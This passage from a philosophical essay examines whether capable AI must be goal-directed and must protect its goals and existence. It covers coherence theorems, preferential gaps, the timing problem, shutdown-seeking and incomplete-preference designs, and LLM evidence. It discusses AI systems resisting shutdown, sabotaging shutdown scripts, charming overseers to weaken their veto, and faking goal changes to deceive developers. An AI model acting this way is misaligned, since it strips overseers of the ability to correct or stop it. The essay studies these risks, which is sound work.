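|---|---|---|
| Apple for cherry | Cherry | 9 |
| Cherry for banana | Banana | 8 |
| Banana for apple | Apple | 7 |

In this money pump, the agent regards each trade as an improvement, but it ends the cycle with the apple it started with and 3 fewer coins. After two more cycles it has 1 coin left.

The usual argument combines money pumps with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. *Transitivity* rules out circles like the one above. *Completeness* means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Independence* means that if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and some third option to a gamble between Y and that option at the same odds. *Continuity*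 means, roughly, that however bad an outcome is, the agent would accept a small enough risk of it to get something better.

The argument is that others can exploit an agent that violates the axioms, and a very capable AI would not let them. It would therefore maximise expected utility, and so pursue goals and seek power. If this is correct, we don't need to assume agency, because it follows from competence.

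### Maximising utility by twitching

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to the last step. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, sets out his objection before answering it. It relies on the fact that any behaviour whatsoever maximises some utility function. Take a robot that lies on the floor and twitches. Let *h* be the history of the world so far and *a* an action, and define

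*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the robot in fact does *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The robot gets the highest possible utility at every moment, so it is a perfect maximiser. But it isn't trying to achieve anything, and it would keep twitching in the same way if someone came to unplug it.

Even the fruit trader could be consistent. Grace points out that an airline hasn't tricked a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, because she wanted to spend time there. Similarly, the trader might enjoy passing fruit around in a circle and think it worth 3 coins. Karnofsky had already made the general point in 2012 that one could fit a utility function to any set of actions, including those of Google Maps.

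*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's reasoning to two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. Maximising a utility function therefore does not make a system goal-directed. The comment's author accepts this as technically sound but thinks Shah overlooks an important connection between consistency and goals.

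The argument Shah criticises needs a very wide sense of "utility maximiser" to claim that every competent system is one, and a much narrower sense to conclude that such systems are dangerous. The wide sense works like Matthiessen's hidden edges. If we can choose the utility function after seeing the behaviour, every system has one, and knowing this tells us nothing about what a system will do. But the twitching robot is only a local counterexample, because it refutes a step in the argument and leaves open whether capable AI systems will have goals. Shah himself thinks people will probably build systems that do, and denies only that the theorem proves it.

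Grace makes two replies. The first is that the original argument can be useful without ruling out any behaviour, because a pressure towards consistency could make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others. The second is that behaviour can look consistent from outside even when the preferences producing it are not. She imagines two cars parked in driveways, each with a couple inside. One couple are happy sitting there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are stationary, but the second will probably drive off once the couple in it agree.

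Grace also describes an assistant program that offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to pay $7 for a version with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership without the morning classes it upgraded to get. Its goal may have been exactly that sequence of purchases, but more likely its goals are for the user to have both a good membership and money, and it weighs them differently in each comparison. In that case the program, its designers and its users all have a reason to correct it. Grace expects the corrected program to resemble the old one but waste less, and so to pursue what it already favoured more consistently. She thinks the correction is very unlikely to produce something like the twitching robot.

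This is a good response to a local counterexample. Grace replaces the claim that competence logically guarantees goals with a weaker claim about probabilities. She concedes that nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and that it hasn't made humans consistent in hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise accepts that consistency does not logically require goal-directed behaviour.

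Her reply is also limited, as she acknowledges, because the pressure towards consistency does not obviously apply to a system with nothing like preferences. Google Maps, for example, has no conflicting desires to reconcile. The pressure can make a confused agent more effective, but it gives little reason to think that a tool will become an agent.

The dispute later revived online. A defender of the original argument said that Shah's objection missed the point, because training that grades an AI on later outcomes would remove any preference for going round in circles. Another participant replied that this was a good argument, but also the premise that earlier versions had left out. We need a reason to think that the agent cares about outcomes before we can conclude that a highly competent agent will seek power. That reason can come from facts about training, but not from a theorem about consistent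 preferences. In Lakatos's terms, agency was a hidden lemma in the argument from consistency, even though Omohundro had stated it in his definition.

### Preferences with gaps

Shah did not dispute the earlier steps of the argument, but Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes the claim that others can exploit any agent that does not maximise expected utility. Thornley examined the theorems that people cite for this claim and found that none of them proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, is not about exploitation. Money-pump arguments are, but they rest on assumptions about how the agent will act, so their conclusions are not theorems.

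Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent between them, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. But it may have no preference between those either, even though it prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and it violates completeness.

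An agent like this might let itself be exploited, but its preferences don't force it to. Suppose it has the egg and a dollar, and we offer it the album in exchange. It has no objection, so it might accept. If we then offer the egg alone for the album, it might accept again and end up a dollar poorer. Thornley suggests that it avoid this by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Having traded away the egg and the dollar, it would then refuse the egg alone and keep the album.

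Thornley shows that this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. The agent can't be represented as maximising expected utility, yet nobody can pump money out of it by exploiting the gaps in its preferences. He adds that the best recent money pumps for the other three axioms all rely on completeness, so they don't work against this agent either.

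A critic compared Thornley's argument to pointing at a rock and saying that the theorems don't apply to it because it has no preferences. Thornley answered that a rock can count as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete, and that his agent could be arbitrarily powerful. Dismissing his example as a rock would therefore bar a genuine agent from counting as a counterexample. Another critic thought that an agent with one gap in its preferences would differ very little from an ordinary maximiser. Thornley agreed but said that an agent could have any number of gaps and might then behave quite differently.

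Thornley's agent still has goals. It prefers having the extra dollar to not having it, and it might seek power to get it. So his argument shows that goals need not have the structure that the theorems describe, not that a capable AI could do without goals. Some researchers hope to use other structures to build agents that accept being shut down.

In a paper summarised by Riley Harris, the philosopher Adam Bales rejects all three claims the argument needs: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict the behaviour of an agent that maximises it. His objection to the second claim is that an AI could violate continuity without being exploited. An AI that regards the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad would pay a penny to eliminate a 10 per cent chance of it, a 0.01 per cent chance, or any smaller chance.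 This may be odd, but it isn't a certain loss, because the AI gets something it cares about for its penny. Bales suggests that knowing what sort of goals, if any, advanced AI is likely to develop may sometimes matter more than having a formal model of how it makes decisions.

### Does finishing a long job require wanting something?

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares of MIRI argued for a connection between competence and goals without using a theorem. He was answering people who thought language models had turned out not to want much. He noted that AI systems of the time were also poor at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and claimed that the lack of wanting and the poor performance were more or less the same fact.

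Soares defines an AI as wanting an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many different starting points and despite many different obstacles, whatever goes on inside it. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but you might start to talk as if it did if it spat out the oranges you had put in it, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Long projects always run into unexpected obstacles, and a system that wandered off after each one would never finish. So a system that does finish must keep returning to some target.

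He adds that the target need not be the one the developers trained for. For example, humans evolved under pressure to leave descendants, but they came to want good meals, warmth and admiring friends, so they invented birth control. He also thinks that a system skilled at overcoming obstacles will treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

Soares states his definition clearly, so he is not quietly changing the meaning of a word. The definition also resembles the test of an agent's goals that Armstrong had proposed ten years earlier. But it makes the main claim close to true by definition, as Soares almost admits when he calls the claim nearly tautological. If doing a long task and wanting something both mean reaching a target despite obstacles, then the two must go together. The claim therefore can't be evidence that a system wants anything in a richer sense.

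Critics soon noticed that a system could want something, by Soares's definition, only because a user asked for it. Suppose you ask a language model how to get something given the obstacles, and connect the model to machinery that carries out its suggestions. The combined system meets the definition, but may stop wanting that thing when you ask for something else. One of Soares's defenders agreed that such a system would be very safe and would still count as wanting. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, a reply in the same discussion, says that language models with suitable training, prompts and supporting software already want things, and that wanting comes in degrees.

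That defence is consistent, but it makes the argument depend entirely on the step from wanting to danger. A system that keeps looking for another supplier when the first runs out of steel need not resist its owner when she cancels the order. Whether training that produces the first kind of persistence also produces the second is an empirical question. A review below Soares's post lists ways it might not: the system might have a stronger desire to act with integrity, its persistence might not extend to situations unlike its training, or people might keep a human in charge of each step.

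Soares clarifies his definition and then adds a new empirical premise. The argument would become monster-adjustment if someone used the definition to show that a helpful assistant "wants" things, and then drew conclusions that hold only for agents that would fight to keep their goals. Soares could also be wrong about how much persistence long tasks require. Critics have suggested that designing a rocket may involve fewer surprises than managing a project, and that a model can foreshadow a novel's ending by planning it before starting to write.

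### The stadium-builder

In 2025 a critic of MIRI's more recent arguments gave the name *diagnostic dilution* to the error of drawing conclusions from a description that leaves out something relevant. For example, someone wondering how many children a new acquaintance has might reason that the answer is a whole number that a computer can store in 32 bits, that almost all such numbers are above a million, and that the acquaintance therefore probably has more than a million children. The mistake is to replace what they know, that the number counts children, with a weaker fact that follows from it, that the number fits in 32 bits, and to reason from that alone.

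In the critic's version of MIRI's argument, which the critic admits is a caricature, an AI that can build football stadiums must behave in many ways like an agent pursuing a goal. Most agents pursuing goals would eliminate anyone who threatened them, so the AI probably would too. But an AI building a stadium would deal with architects, suppliers and planning officers, and nothing in the job requires it to eliminate anyone. We reach the conclusion only if we ignore the stadium and think about goal-directed agents in general.

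One respondent argued that the error was unlikely to matter here. Suppose that 99 per cent of goal-directed agents would eliminate threats, but only 10 per cent of agents that do long, complex tasks would. Out of 10,000 goal-directed agents, at most 100 would not eliminate threats. Nine in ten of the agents that do long tasks would be among those 100, so there could be no more than 111 such agents among the 10,000. The respondent thought it absurd that agents doing long tasks would be so rare, since they seem to be the standard example of goal-directed agents.

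The critic answered that they could easily be that rare, because people listing useful jobs for AI think of things like building stadiums, while theorists talking about most possible agents have in mind a vast space of goals, nearly all of which nobody would ask for. The typicality assumption is at issue again, and the critic is right that it needs support, since a defender can't establish what a stadium-builder will do by counting agents that don't build stadiums.

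Other replies did better because they addressed the stadium example directly. One was that a real builder has to cope with squatters, dishonest contractors and hostile officials, so it needs some ability to deal with opposition. Another was that a finished stadium is an unusually safe target. An AI that had to run the stadium for the highest possible income would never be finished, and taking over the economy might begin to look useful. A third was that developers can't specify a pure stadium-builder and instead get some system that looked like one during training but may behave differently afterwards. Each reply gives a reason to think that the assumptions of horizon, price or typicality might hold for systems that people will build, but none answers the critic's point about the general inference.

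### Turning tools into agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen gave a more direct reason to expect agents, arguing that they will outcompete tools. A tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it, which takes time and money. Agents should also become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to examine, which experiments to run and which calculations are worth doing, and learn from the results.

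Participants in the debate over Karnofsky's proposal had already offered examples of agents being more useful than tools. A program that advises people on which shares to buy will lose to automated traders that act within milliseconds. A car that drives you to your destination is useful in a way that driving advice can't be. Someone who could use only tools may therefore still choose an agent, and a company that sells only tools may lose customers.

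Branwen's argument doesn't redefine anything, so Google Maps is still a tool and the instrumental convergence thesis still doesn't cover it. The argument is about what people will do, and it could turn out to be wrong, for example if laws forbade autonomous systems or customers found them too unreliable. It is the kind of independent support that the test of application requires. It also fits into Carlsmith's argument, whose second premise is that there will be strong incentives to build agentic systems.

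The argument that people will build agents supports only the agency assumption. Someone in the tool AI debate imagined telling a superintelligent car to reach Albany as fast as possible, and the car sending manipulative emails to persuade other drivers to stay at home. The car is an agent, and even this short errand gives it a reason to influence people, but it has no reason to do anything after it reaches Albany. A defender must still argue separately that agents will have goals that extend beyond such errands.

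Experience with large language models led some people to the stronger view that agency emerges by default in capable systems and is hard to keep out, much as security flaws are hard to keep out of software. This too is an empirical claim. If it is true, a company that set out to build tools might end up with agents. People discussing the stadium-builder in 2025 disagreed about how to read the newer reasoning models. Some saw these models as working out what task a prompt sets and then pursuing it, which is a kind of goal-directedness, although the goal changes with each new prompt.

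### Do more capable models behave more consistently?

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) tests a related idea by looking at how models fail. A model's errors should repeat across attempts at the same task if it is pursuing the wrong goal, and vary if it is muddled. The paper gives a model the same task repeatedly and divides the error into bias, the part that repeats, and variance, the scatter between attempts. It defines incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

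They found that failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy tasks, but in several settings they were less coherent than smaller ones. The researchers concluded that scale alone is unlikely to remove incoherence, and that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

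If that is right, it counts against the idea that competence automatically brings consistency, and it suggests that Grace's pressure is weak in present training or that other forces oppose it. But incoherence here means the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. Suppose a small model has an error of 10, with 8 from bias and 2 from variance, and a larger model has an error of 2, with 0.5 from bias and 1.5 from variance. Incoherence has risen from 20 to 75 per cent, although the larger model's answers are more accurate and less scattered.

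A system can also have a goal and still fail in scattered ways. A chess player who loses ten games in ten different ways was trying to win all of them. Testing whether a model has a goal in Soares's sense would require putting different obstacles in its way, including a person telling it to stop, and seeing whether it keeps coming back to the same outcome.

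## Must a rational agent protect its goals and its existence?

People who want to stop an AI can turn it off or change what it is trying to do. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, many intelligent agents would resist either. Bostrom's list of things that help with a wide range of goals includes survival and "goal-content integrity", keeping one's final goals as they are. He thinks goal-content integrity is in a sense even more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself to another machine does not need the original to survive, as long as something goes on pursuing its goal.

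Bostrom's argument about goals relies on the persistence assumption, which is that the agent acts now so that its present goals will be achieved later. Three philosophers have argued that rationality does not require agents to do this. Others have designed agents that would have no reason to keep themselves running.

### Bostrom's exceptions

Bostrom's argument applies only to final goals, since any sensible agent revises its instrumental goals as it learns more. He then lists four situations in which an agent might deliberately change a final goal.

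One reason for an agent to change its goals is to be trusted. Suppose a paperclip-maker could borrow a factory and make 1,000 paperclips if it promised to hand over 100 of them afterwards. Once it had the paperclips, it would have no reason to part with any, so a factory owner who could read its goals would refuse to lend the factory. If it first adopted keeping promises as a final goal, and let the owner check that it had, it would end up with 900 paperclips instead of none.

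Other people may also have preferences about what the agent wants, and the agent may have reason to satisfy or frustrate them. Or the agent may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Finally, a goal takes up storage and processing. If maintaining a clause uses resources that could make one paperclip, and the clause has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever making a difference worth 500 paperclips, its expected benefit is 0.05 paperclips and the agent should delete it.

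In a footnote, Bostrom adds the case of an agent that treats its own choices as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose. Such an agent might become altruistic towards the others because doing so would be evidence that they had done the same. He says it could get the same result by acting as if it had the altruistic goal.

This list of exceptions resembles Beta's list of solids that break Euler's formula, but every exception here breaks the same assumption, that a goal matters only through the agent's later choices. Omohundro's obscure agent broke it too. The factory owner reacts to the goal itself, the would-be compassionate agent cares about the goal itself, and storing a clause of the goal uses resources even if the clause never affects a choice. One condition could therefore replace the whole list. Bostrom never states this condition, but his exceptions pass the test of origin,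 and he published them together with the thesis.

These exceptions may not be rare either, because the developers who inspect and retrain AI systems have strong preferences about the systems' goals. But an agent in that position could pretend to have changed its goal, which would serve the old goal better if nobody could tell. Bostrom's example of the trustworthy agent works only because others can verify the change.

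### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent can drop a goal even in ordinary circumstances and still be rational. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Defenders of instrumental convergence can appeal only to means-rationality, because they want the thesis to cover agents with goals as pointless as counting sand.

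A critic gives a simplified version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal after the first day unless she presses a button that preserves it, but she doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, when she wants the wall to be blue, and stops on the second, when she no longer wants that. Southan and colleagues conclude that she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has at the time.

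An obvious objection, which the paper discusses as the "delay objection", is that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted the wall to be blue and could see that it wouldn't be. Southan and colleagues accept that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself of something you will need, as Marian would if she threw away her brushes on the first evening. But they think a goal is different from a brush. Abandoning the goal can't make her fail at it while she still has it, and once she has lost it, not achieving it is no longer a failure by her own standards.

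The critic answers that an agent is means-irrational when it doesn't take the means to its end, whatever happens later. This seems right. Someone who wants to catch tomorrow's train and doesn't bother to buy a ticket is irrational today, even if he dies in the night and so never misses the train. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a wider class of cases in which each choice in a series seems to suit a person's concerns but the series as a whole serves them badly. Checking Marian's conduct one moment at a time could miss such a fault.

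Southan and colleagues can draw some support from the philosophical view that means-rationality requires an agent either to take the means to an end or to give up the end. A student who stops wanting to be a dentist is not irrational for skipping dental school. But the student has already changed her mind, whereas Marian still wants a blue wall and is deciding whether to let herself stop wanting one.

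### How an agent judges its own future

Several people in the forum discussion of the paper thought that its argument applied only to agents that fail to look ahead, or that judge the future by whatever goals they will have then. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) had formally studied how such agents differ from ones that look ahead and judge the future by their current goals. The difference matters for an AI that makes 10 paperclips a day for ten days and can rewrite its goal on the first evening. It could switch to making 10 cakes a day, or it could adopt a goal that scores 1,000 points a day whatever happens, in which case it would make nothing.

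| How the AI scores the ten days | Keep the goal | Switch to cakes | Switch to the easy goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its present goal throughout | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| By whatever goal it has each day | 100 | 100 | 9,010 |
| By the first day only | 10 | 10 | 10 |

An AI that uses the top row keeps its goal. One that uses the middle row changes its goal to whatever is easiest to satisfy, and one that uses the bottom row is indifferent to whether its goal changes. Everitt and colleagues concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if an agent foresees the effects of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function.

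Southan rejected the suggestion that the paper assumes one of the lower rows. The claim was only that dropping a goal doesn't dissatisfy the agent, not that it satisfies the agent. One could add a row that counts failures at goals the AI has at the time, and every option would score zero on it. But an agent that cared about that row would be trying to avoid failures, and could do so by giving up all its goals at once. Marian wants the wall to be blue, and her options are not equal by that standard.

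### Is keeping a goal part of having one?

One participant in the discussion replied that, for at least some goals, wanting to keep the goal is part of having it. Gandhi, for example, would presumably refuse a pill that would make him want to commit murder, and refusing it seems to be part of caring about not killing. Another participant argued that if an agent doesn't care whether it achieves something, that thing isn't a "goal" in the ordinary sense.

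Southan prefers to define a final goal more broadly, as anything an agent pursues for its own sake. He imagines an altruist called Ally, an egoist called Egon and an AI that wants to destroy buildings. Ally and Egon may be attached to their goals in a way the AI is not. But Southan would want an explanation of why they ought to protect those goals, and he doubts he would agree with it.

Claiming that nothing is a goal unless the agent would keep it is monster-barring. People often give up goals. If someone trained for the Olympics for six years and then lost interest, it would be odd to tell her that she had never really wanted to go. Häggström made the same mistake when he said that a paperclip-maker that changed its mind must have had a different goal all along.

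A more modest claim is that an agent with a goal chooses actions for their expected effect on that goal, including effects through its own later choices. This claim fits Omohundro's 2008 definition of an intelligent system, and Bostrom's 2012 argument is explicitly about a present reason to serve "present final goals", so the claim was not invented to answer the timing problem. It also allows counterexamples, because it doesn't mention keeping goals. Applied to Bostrom's factory, it implies that the agent should change its goal. The defender of the Gandhi comparison noticed that a label such as "self-preserving preferences" would sound circular, but pointed out that the formula behind it, the top row of the table, never refers to self-preservation.

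So the reply describes one kind of goal fairly, but it doesn't show that every agent has goals of that kind. Southan also has a good reason to prefer the broad definition, because the thesis is supposed to cover minds that may be nothing like ours. If a defender accepts that definition, an agent that pursues paperclips today and doesn't mind losing the goal tomorrow is a genuine counterexample to a step of the argument, and the defender has to make the persistence assumption an explicit condition.

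### What rationality requires and what agents do

Even if Southan and colleagues are right that Marian does nothing irrational, it doesn't follow that agents like her will be common. Rationality doesn't require anyone to eat breakfast, but most people do. A program that picks whichever action leads to the most paperclips over ten years will keep its goal, whether or not dropping it would be irrational. Southan and colleagues deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goal, but not that keeping it usually makes the agent more likely to achieve it.

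Bostrom's thesis is about what many agents are likely to do, so it does not depend on rationality requiring them to do it. Gallow, for instance, found a bias towards keeping one's desires without assuming that agents were obliged to keep them. The timing problem does refute the direct inference from "rational" to "will protect its goals". It also draws attention to how an agent's preferences treat the future, which depends on how people build the agent.

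One participant in the discussion tried to supply evidence about that. He argued that AI systems will probably have preferences that favour their own continuation, because humans have them, present AI systems seem to have something similar, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems without them. Southan found this plausible but pointed out that the argument assumes more than Bostrom and Omohundro wanted to, since it holds only if a superintelligence is not too alien.

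Advanced AI systems might not be safe even if they did let their goals change, because a system could replace a harmless goal with a worse one.

### When being overruled helps

People who can retrain an AI or switch it off have a kind of veto over its goal. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that this veto lowers the expected achievement of almost any goal that an agent regards as settled. Suppose an AI's project is worth 100 to it if people leave it alone and 0 if they intervene. If the risk of intervention is 5 per cent, the project's expected value is 95. If the AI could reduce that risk to 1 per cent by charming its overseers, the expected value would rise to 99, or 98 after subtracting 1 for the effort.

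Clark thinks that a sincere concern for human welfare would keep an AI from destroying humanity but not from managing its overseers, because it could charm them without hurting them. He adds that the veto gives the AI an incentive to weaken it only if some way of doing so has benefits that outweigh its drawbacks, which is the price assumption again.

Clark's argument covers only agents that see no value in being corrected. A robot might believe there is an 80 per cent chance that its owner wants the kitchen painted, which would be worth 10 to her, and a 20 per cent chance that she would hate it, which would be worth −10. If the robot disables its off-switch and paints, the expected value is 8 − 2 = 6. If it leaves the switch alone and she stops it whenever she doesn't want the kitchen painted, the expected value is 8. A robot that wants what she wants therefore does better by letting her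 overrule it, provided that she knows whether she wants the kitchen painted.

Clark says in his abstract that an agent's uncertainty can reverse the incentive, and that people dispute how common agents with settled goals are. This is open lemma-incorporation, but it also means the argument yields no forecast until someone finds out which kind of agent developers are building.

### An AI that wants to be switched off

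In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose the most direct exception to self-preservation, an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. If such an AI could turn itself off, it would do so at once and be useless, so its designers would make shutdown the reward for completing a task. The AI might cook dinner, for example, to get people to press its shutdown button. Goldstein and Robinson also see the goal as a tripwire. If the AI became capable enough to escape its restrictions, it would use its new abilities to turn itself off, and the shutdown would alert people to the danger.

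This AI is consistent with the persistence assumption, because it has a reason to stop anyone from giving it a love of life, which would make it less likely to be switched off. But it violates typicality, because survival does not serve its goal, except for whatever time it needs to earn its shutdown. Like the laundry robot, it refutes Russell's "any goal whatsoever" but not a claim about many or most goals.

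The main objection is that an AI could get people to press the button without cooking dinner, by threatening them or behaving so badly that they had to switch it off. Nate Soares and colleagues raised this worry in a 2015 paper on building AI that accepts correction, and Goldstein and Robinson think designers can overcome it. Their tripwire suggests part of an answer, since an AI powerful enough to terrorise people might find it easier to switch itself off. This answer is weaker for an AI that is good at making threats but bad at breaking into computers.

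Much also depends on the exact goal. An AI that wants people to shut it down once has nothing left to achieve after they do. If it wants to *stay* off, it has a reason to first make sure that nobody can ever restart it, and it might never be sure enough, like the AI that kept recounting its 32 paperclips.

### An AI with no preference about how long it runs

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An AI that wants to be switched off fails the requirement not to try to cause the press. Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when they have to give something up to do so.

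*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out one version of the reasoning. An agent can press its shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. Its preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, it prefers higher chances of better results, and it plans by working backwards from later choices. Given these conditions and a weakened form of the independence axiom, the agent acts on its preferences between the results. It prevents shutdown if it thinks it can do more good by running, and causes shutdown if it thinks it would do better switched off. Many agents would probably think they could do more by running, so many would prevent shutdown.

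Thornley proposes giving up completeness and allowing gaps in the agent's preferences. His agent has preferences between histories in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between histories of different lengths. Suppose the agent makes widgets, someone may press the shutdown button after one step, and blocking the button takes some effort.

| | Widgets if it runs for one step | Widgets if it runs for two steps | Chance of running for two steps |
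|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 3 | 8 | 50% |
| Block the button | 2 | 7 | 90% |

An agent that maximises the expected number of widgets blocks the button, because it expects 6.5 widgets if it blocks and 5.5 if it leaves the button alone. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of run. Leaving the button alone gives 3 widgets rather than 2 if the agent runs for one step, and 8 rather than 7 if it runs for two, so it leaves the button alone. Blocking makes a longer run more likely, but that doesn't count in its favour because the agent doesn't prefer longer runs.

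Indifference between shorter and longer runs would not be enough. An agent indifferent between 3 widgets in one step and 8 in two would prefer 9 in two steps to 3 in one, so it would have a reason to give something up for a longer run. If it instead has a gap in its preferences, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, it can still lack a preference when the 8 widgets become 9.

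This agent still looks ahead and cares about widgets, but it lacks the preference that would turn this care into a wish to keep running. It is therefore a counterexample to the step from having a future goal to wanting to exist to pursue it. Clark says that an agent with such gaps in its preferences falls outside his argument, and that Thornley's proposal succeeds by denying one of the argument's premises rather than disputing its conclusion.

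The design gives the agent no reason to leave the button alone if blocking it takes no time or energy, because both rows would then show 3 and 8 widgets. Thornley answers that resisting always takes at least a little of one or the other. A more serious problem arises if blocking the button also brings in resources. If seizing the building gave the agent 4 widgets in one step and 12 in two, the agent would seize it, because doing so would be better at every length. The proposal removes one reason to resist people but not the reasons that come from wanting more widgets in the time available.

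*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the same problem as a person sending an AI her preferences about its task and an instruction to shut down or not. One of its conditions is that preferences about the task and preferences about shutdown must not depend on each other. The building example would make that separation hard to maintain, because a single action affects both. It is also unclear whether developers can train a large system to have such preferences. Thornley and his collaborators have trained small agents in grid worlds to do something similar, which is encouraging, but those agents are far less capable than a system that could seize a building.

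### Exceptions that people build on purpose

Omohundro said his chess robot's drives would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". A team that builds a shutdown-seeking AI, or trains gaps into an AI's preferences, is explicitly counteracting the drive to survive. So neither design refutes his claim, and a defender who says so isn't redefining anything, because the claim has included this exception since 2008. Thornley's theorems give the claim some support, since they suggest that an AI usually won't be neutral about its off-switch unless someone works to make it so.

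The clause wouldn't help if ordinary training produced an AI with gaps in its preferences, since nobody would have counteracted anything. That isn't far-fetched, because people seem to have such gaps though nobody put them there.

Designed exceptions don't count for much against a thesis about most possible goals either, but they matter a lot to a forecast, because a single good design could end up in millions of machines. Omohundro's clause doesn't indicate how hard the counteracting will be. His claim would be equally true whether designers needed one extra line in a training program or thirty years of research.

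In Lakatos's classroom, the class usually encountered a strange solid first and then looked for the lemma it broke. Thornley instead started from the assumptions of a proof and chose one for his agent to violate. This makes it hard to dismiss the agent as a monster, because the proof shows why its conclusion doesn't apply to the agent.

Both designs depend, awkwardly, on the AI keeping the goals it was given. A shutdown-seeking AI is useful only while it wants to be shut down, and an AI with carefully arranged gaps is safe only while it keeps them. If Southan and colleagues are right that a rational agent may drop any goal, the first AI may stop wanting to be shut down and the second may lose its gaps. Their designers would have to hope that each AI protects its goals and that those goals are the right ones.

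## Is the behaviour of present AI systems being explained away?

Most of the agents discussed so far have been imaginary or confined to small grid worlds. Large language models are real, and both sides cite them. Some models refuse to do harm even when it would help with their task, which seems to be evidence against instrumental convergence. Others sabotage the script that is about to switch them off, which seems to be evidence against the claim by sceptics that such systems don't resist shutdown. Both sides also have reasons for not counting the other side's cases. Some of these reasons only redescribe the case, while others specify a condition that an experimenter could change to see whether the behaviour changes too.

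### The model that wouldn't give everyone tumours

In its conversation with Thorstad, GPT-4o rejected a plan to give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer sooner. The plan comes from a story by Russell in which a superintelligent system pursues its goal literally and ignores everything its designers forgot to mention. GPT-4o received the same badly worded goal but brought up saving lives and preventing suffering, which the goal had left out. Its refusal is therefore a counterexample to one step of the story.

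Thorstad draws on the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who have stressed how well language models understand morality. He thinks this understanding makes the models much less prone to exploit a mistake in their instructions. He also asked GPT-4o about playing a game by collecting keys and ignoring the chests they open, as a simpler agent had done. It rejected the idea because the game gives points for chests. He invites readers to try the question on whichever model they prefer.

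A defender can answer that understanding what people want is different from wanting it, which is the main point of the orthogonality thesis, or that GPT-4o only had to talk. Both replies are fair, and the second can be tested. Researchers could give a model the means to act and a task that a forbidden action would help it finish, then see whether it behaves as well as its answers suggest. If models passed many such tests, defenders should admit that Russell's story describes these models badly.

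### Amodei's hidden assumption

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings, but in the essay Amodei also criticises the argument that AI will seek power. He thinks that people who consider disaster inevitable have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. He says the argument hides many assumptions, and that one of the most important is that an AI must be fixated on a single narrow goal and pursue it by calculating consequences. Anthropic's researchers have found that models are psychologically much more complicated.

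Amodei argues that training could produce a power-seeking model but won't necessarily do so. He calls this a "more moderate and more robust" version of the worry.

The cylinder in Lakatos's classroom exposed an unstated assumption in the same way. But Amodei's assumption is stronger than the argument needs. A person with a dozen interests may want money for all of them, and Tarsney's agents can care about many things. The argument needs only the assumption that the agent's other concerns don't outweigh the benefits of power. A complicated mind is more likely to have a concern that outweighs them, but it may not have one.

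Amodei's company sells the models he describes, which is a reason to check his claim carefully. It holds up fairly well, since Thorstad and Carlsmith had already made similar points about agents with several goals.

### "Actually powerful" agents

One critic of the essay replied that present models fail to behave as the thesis predicts because they aren't very powerful. On this view, their good behaviour doesn't count against a claim about agents that are "actually powerful".

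Restricting the argument to advanced systems sounds like Delta's monster-barring, but earlier texts support the restriction. Omohundro wrote about "sufficiently advanced" systems, Bostrom was mainly concerned with superintelligence, and Carlsmith's first premise is about systems that are "relevantly powerful and agentic". The restriction is less clear in Bostrom's formal statement, which mentions only "intelligent agents" and sets no threshold. Still, nobody introduced the restriction to explain away the good behaviour of present chatbots.

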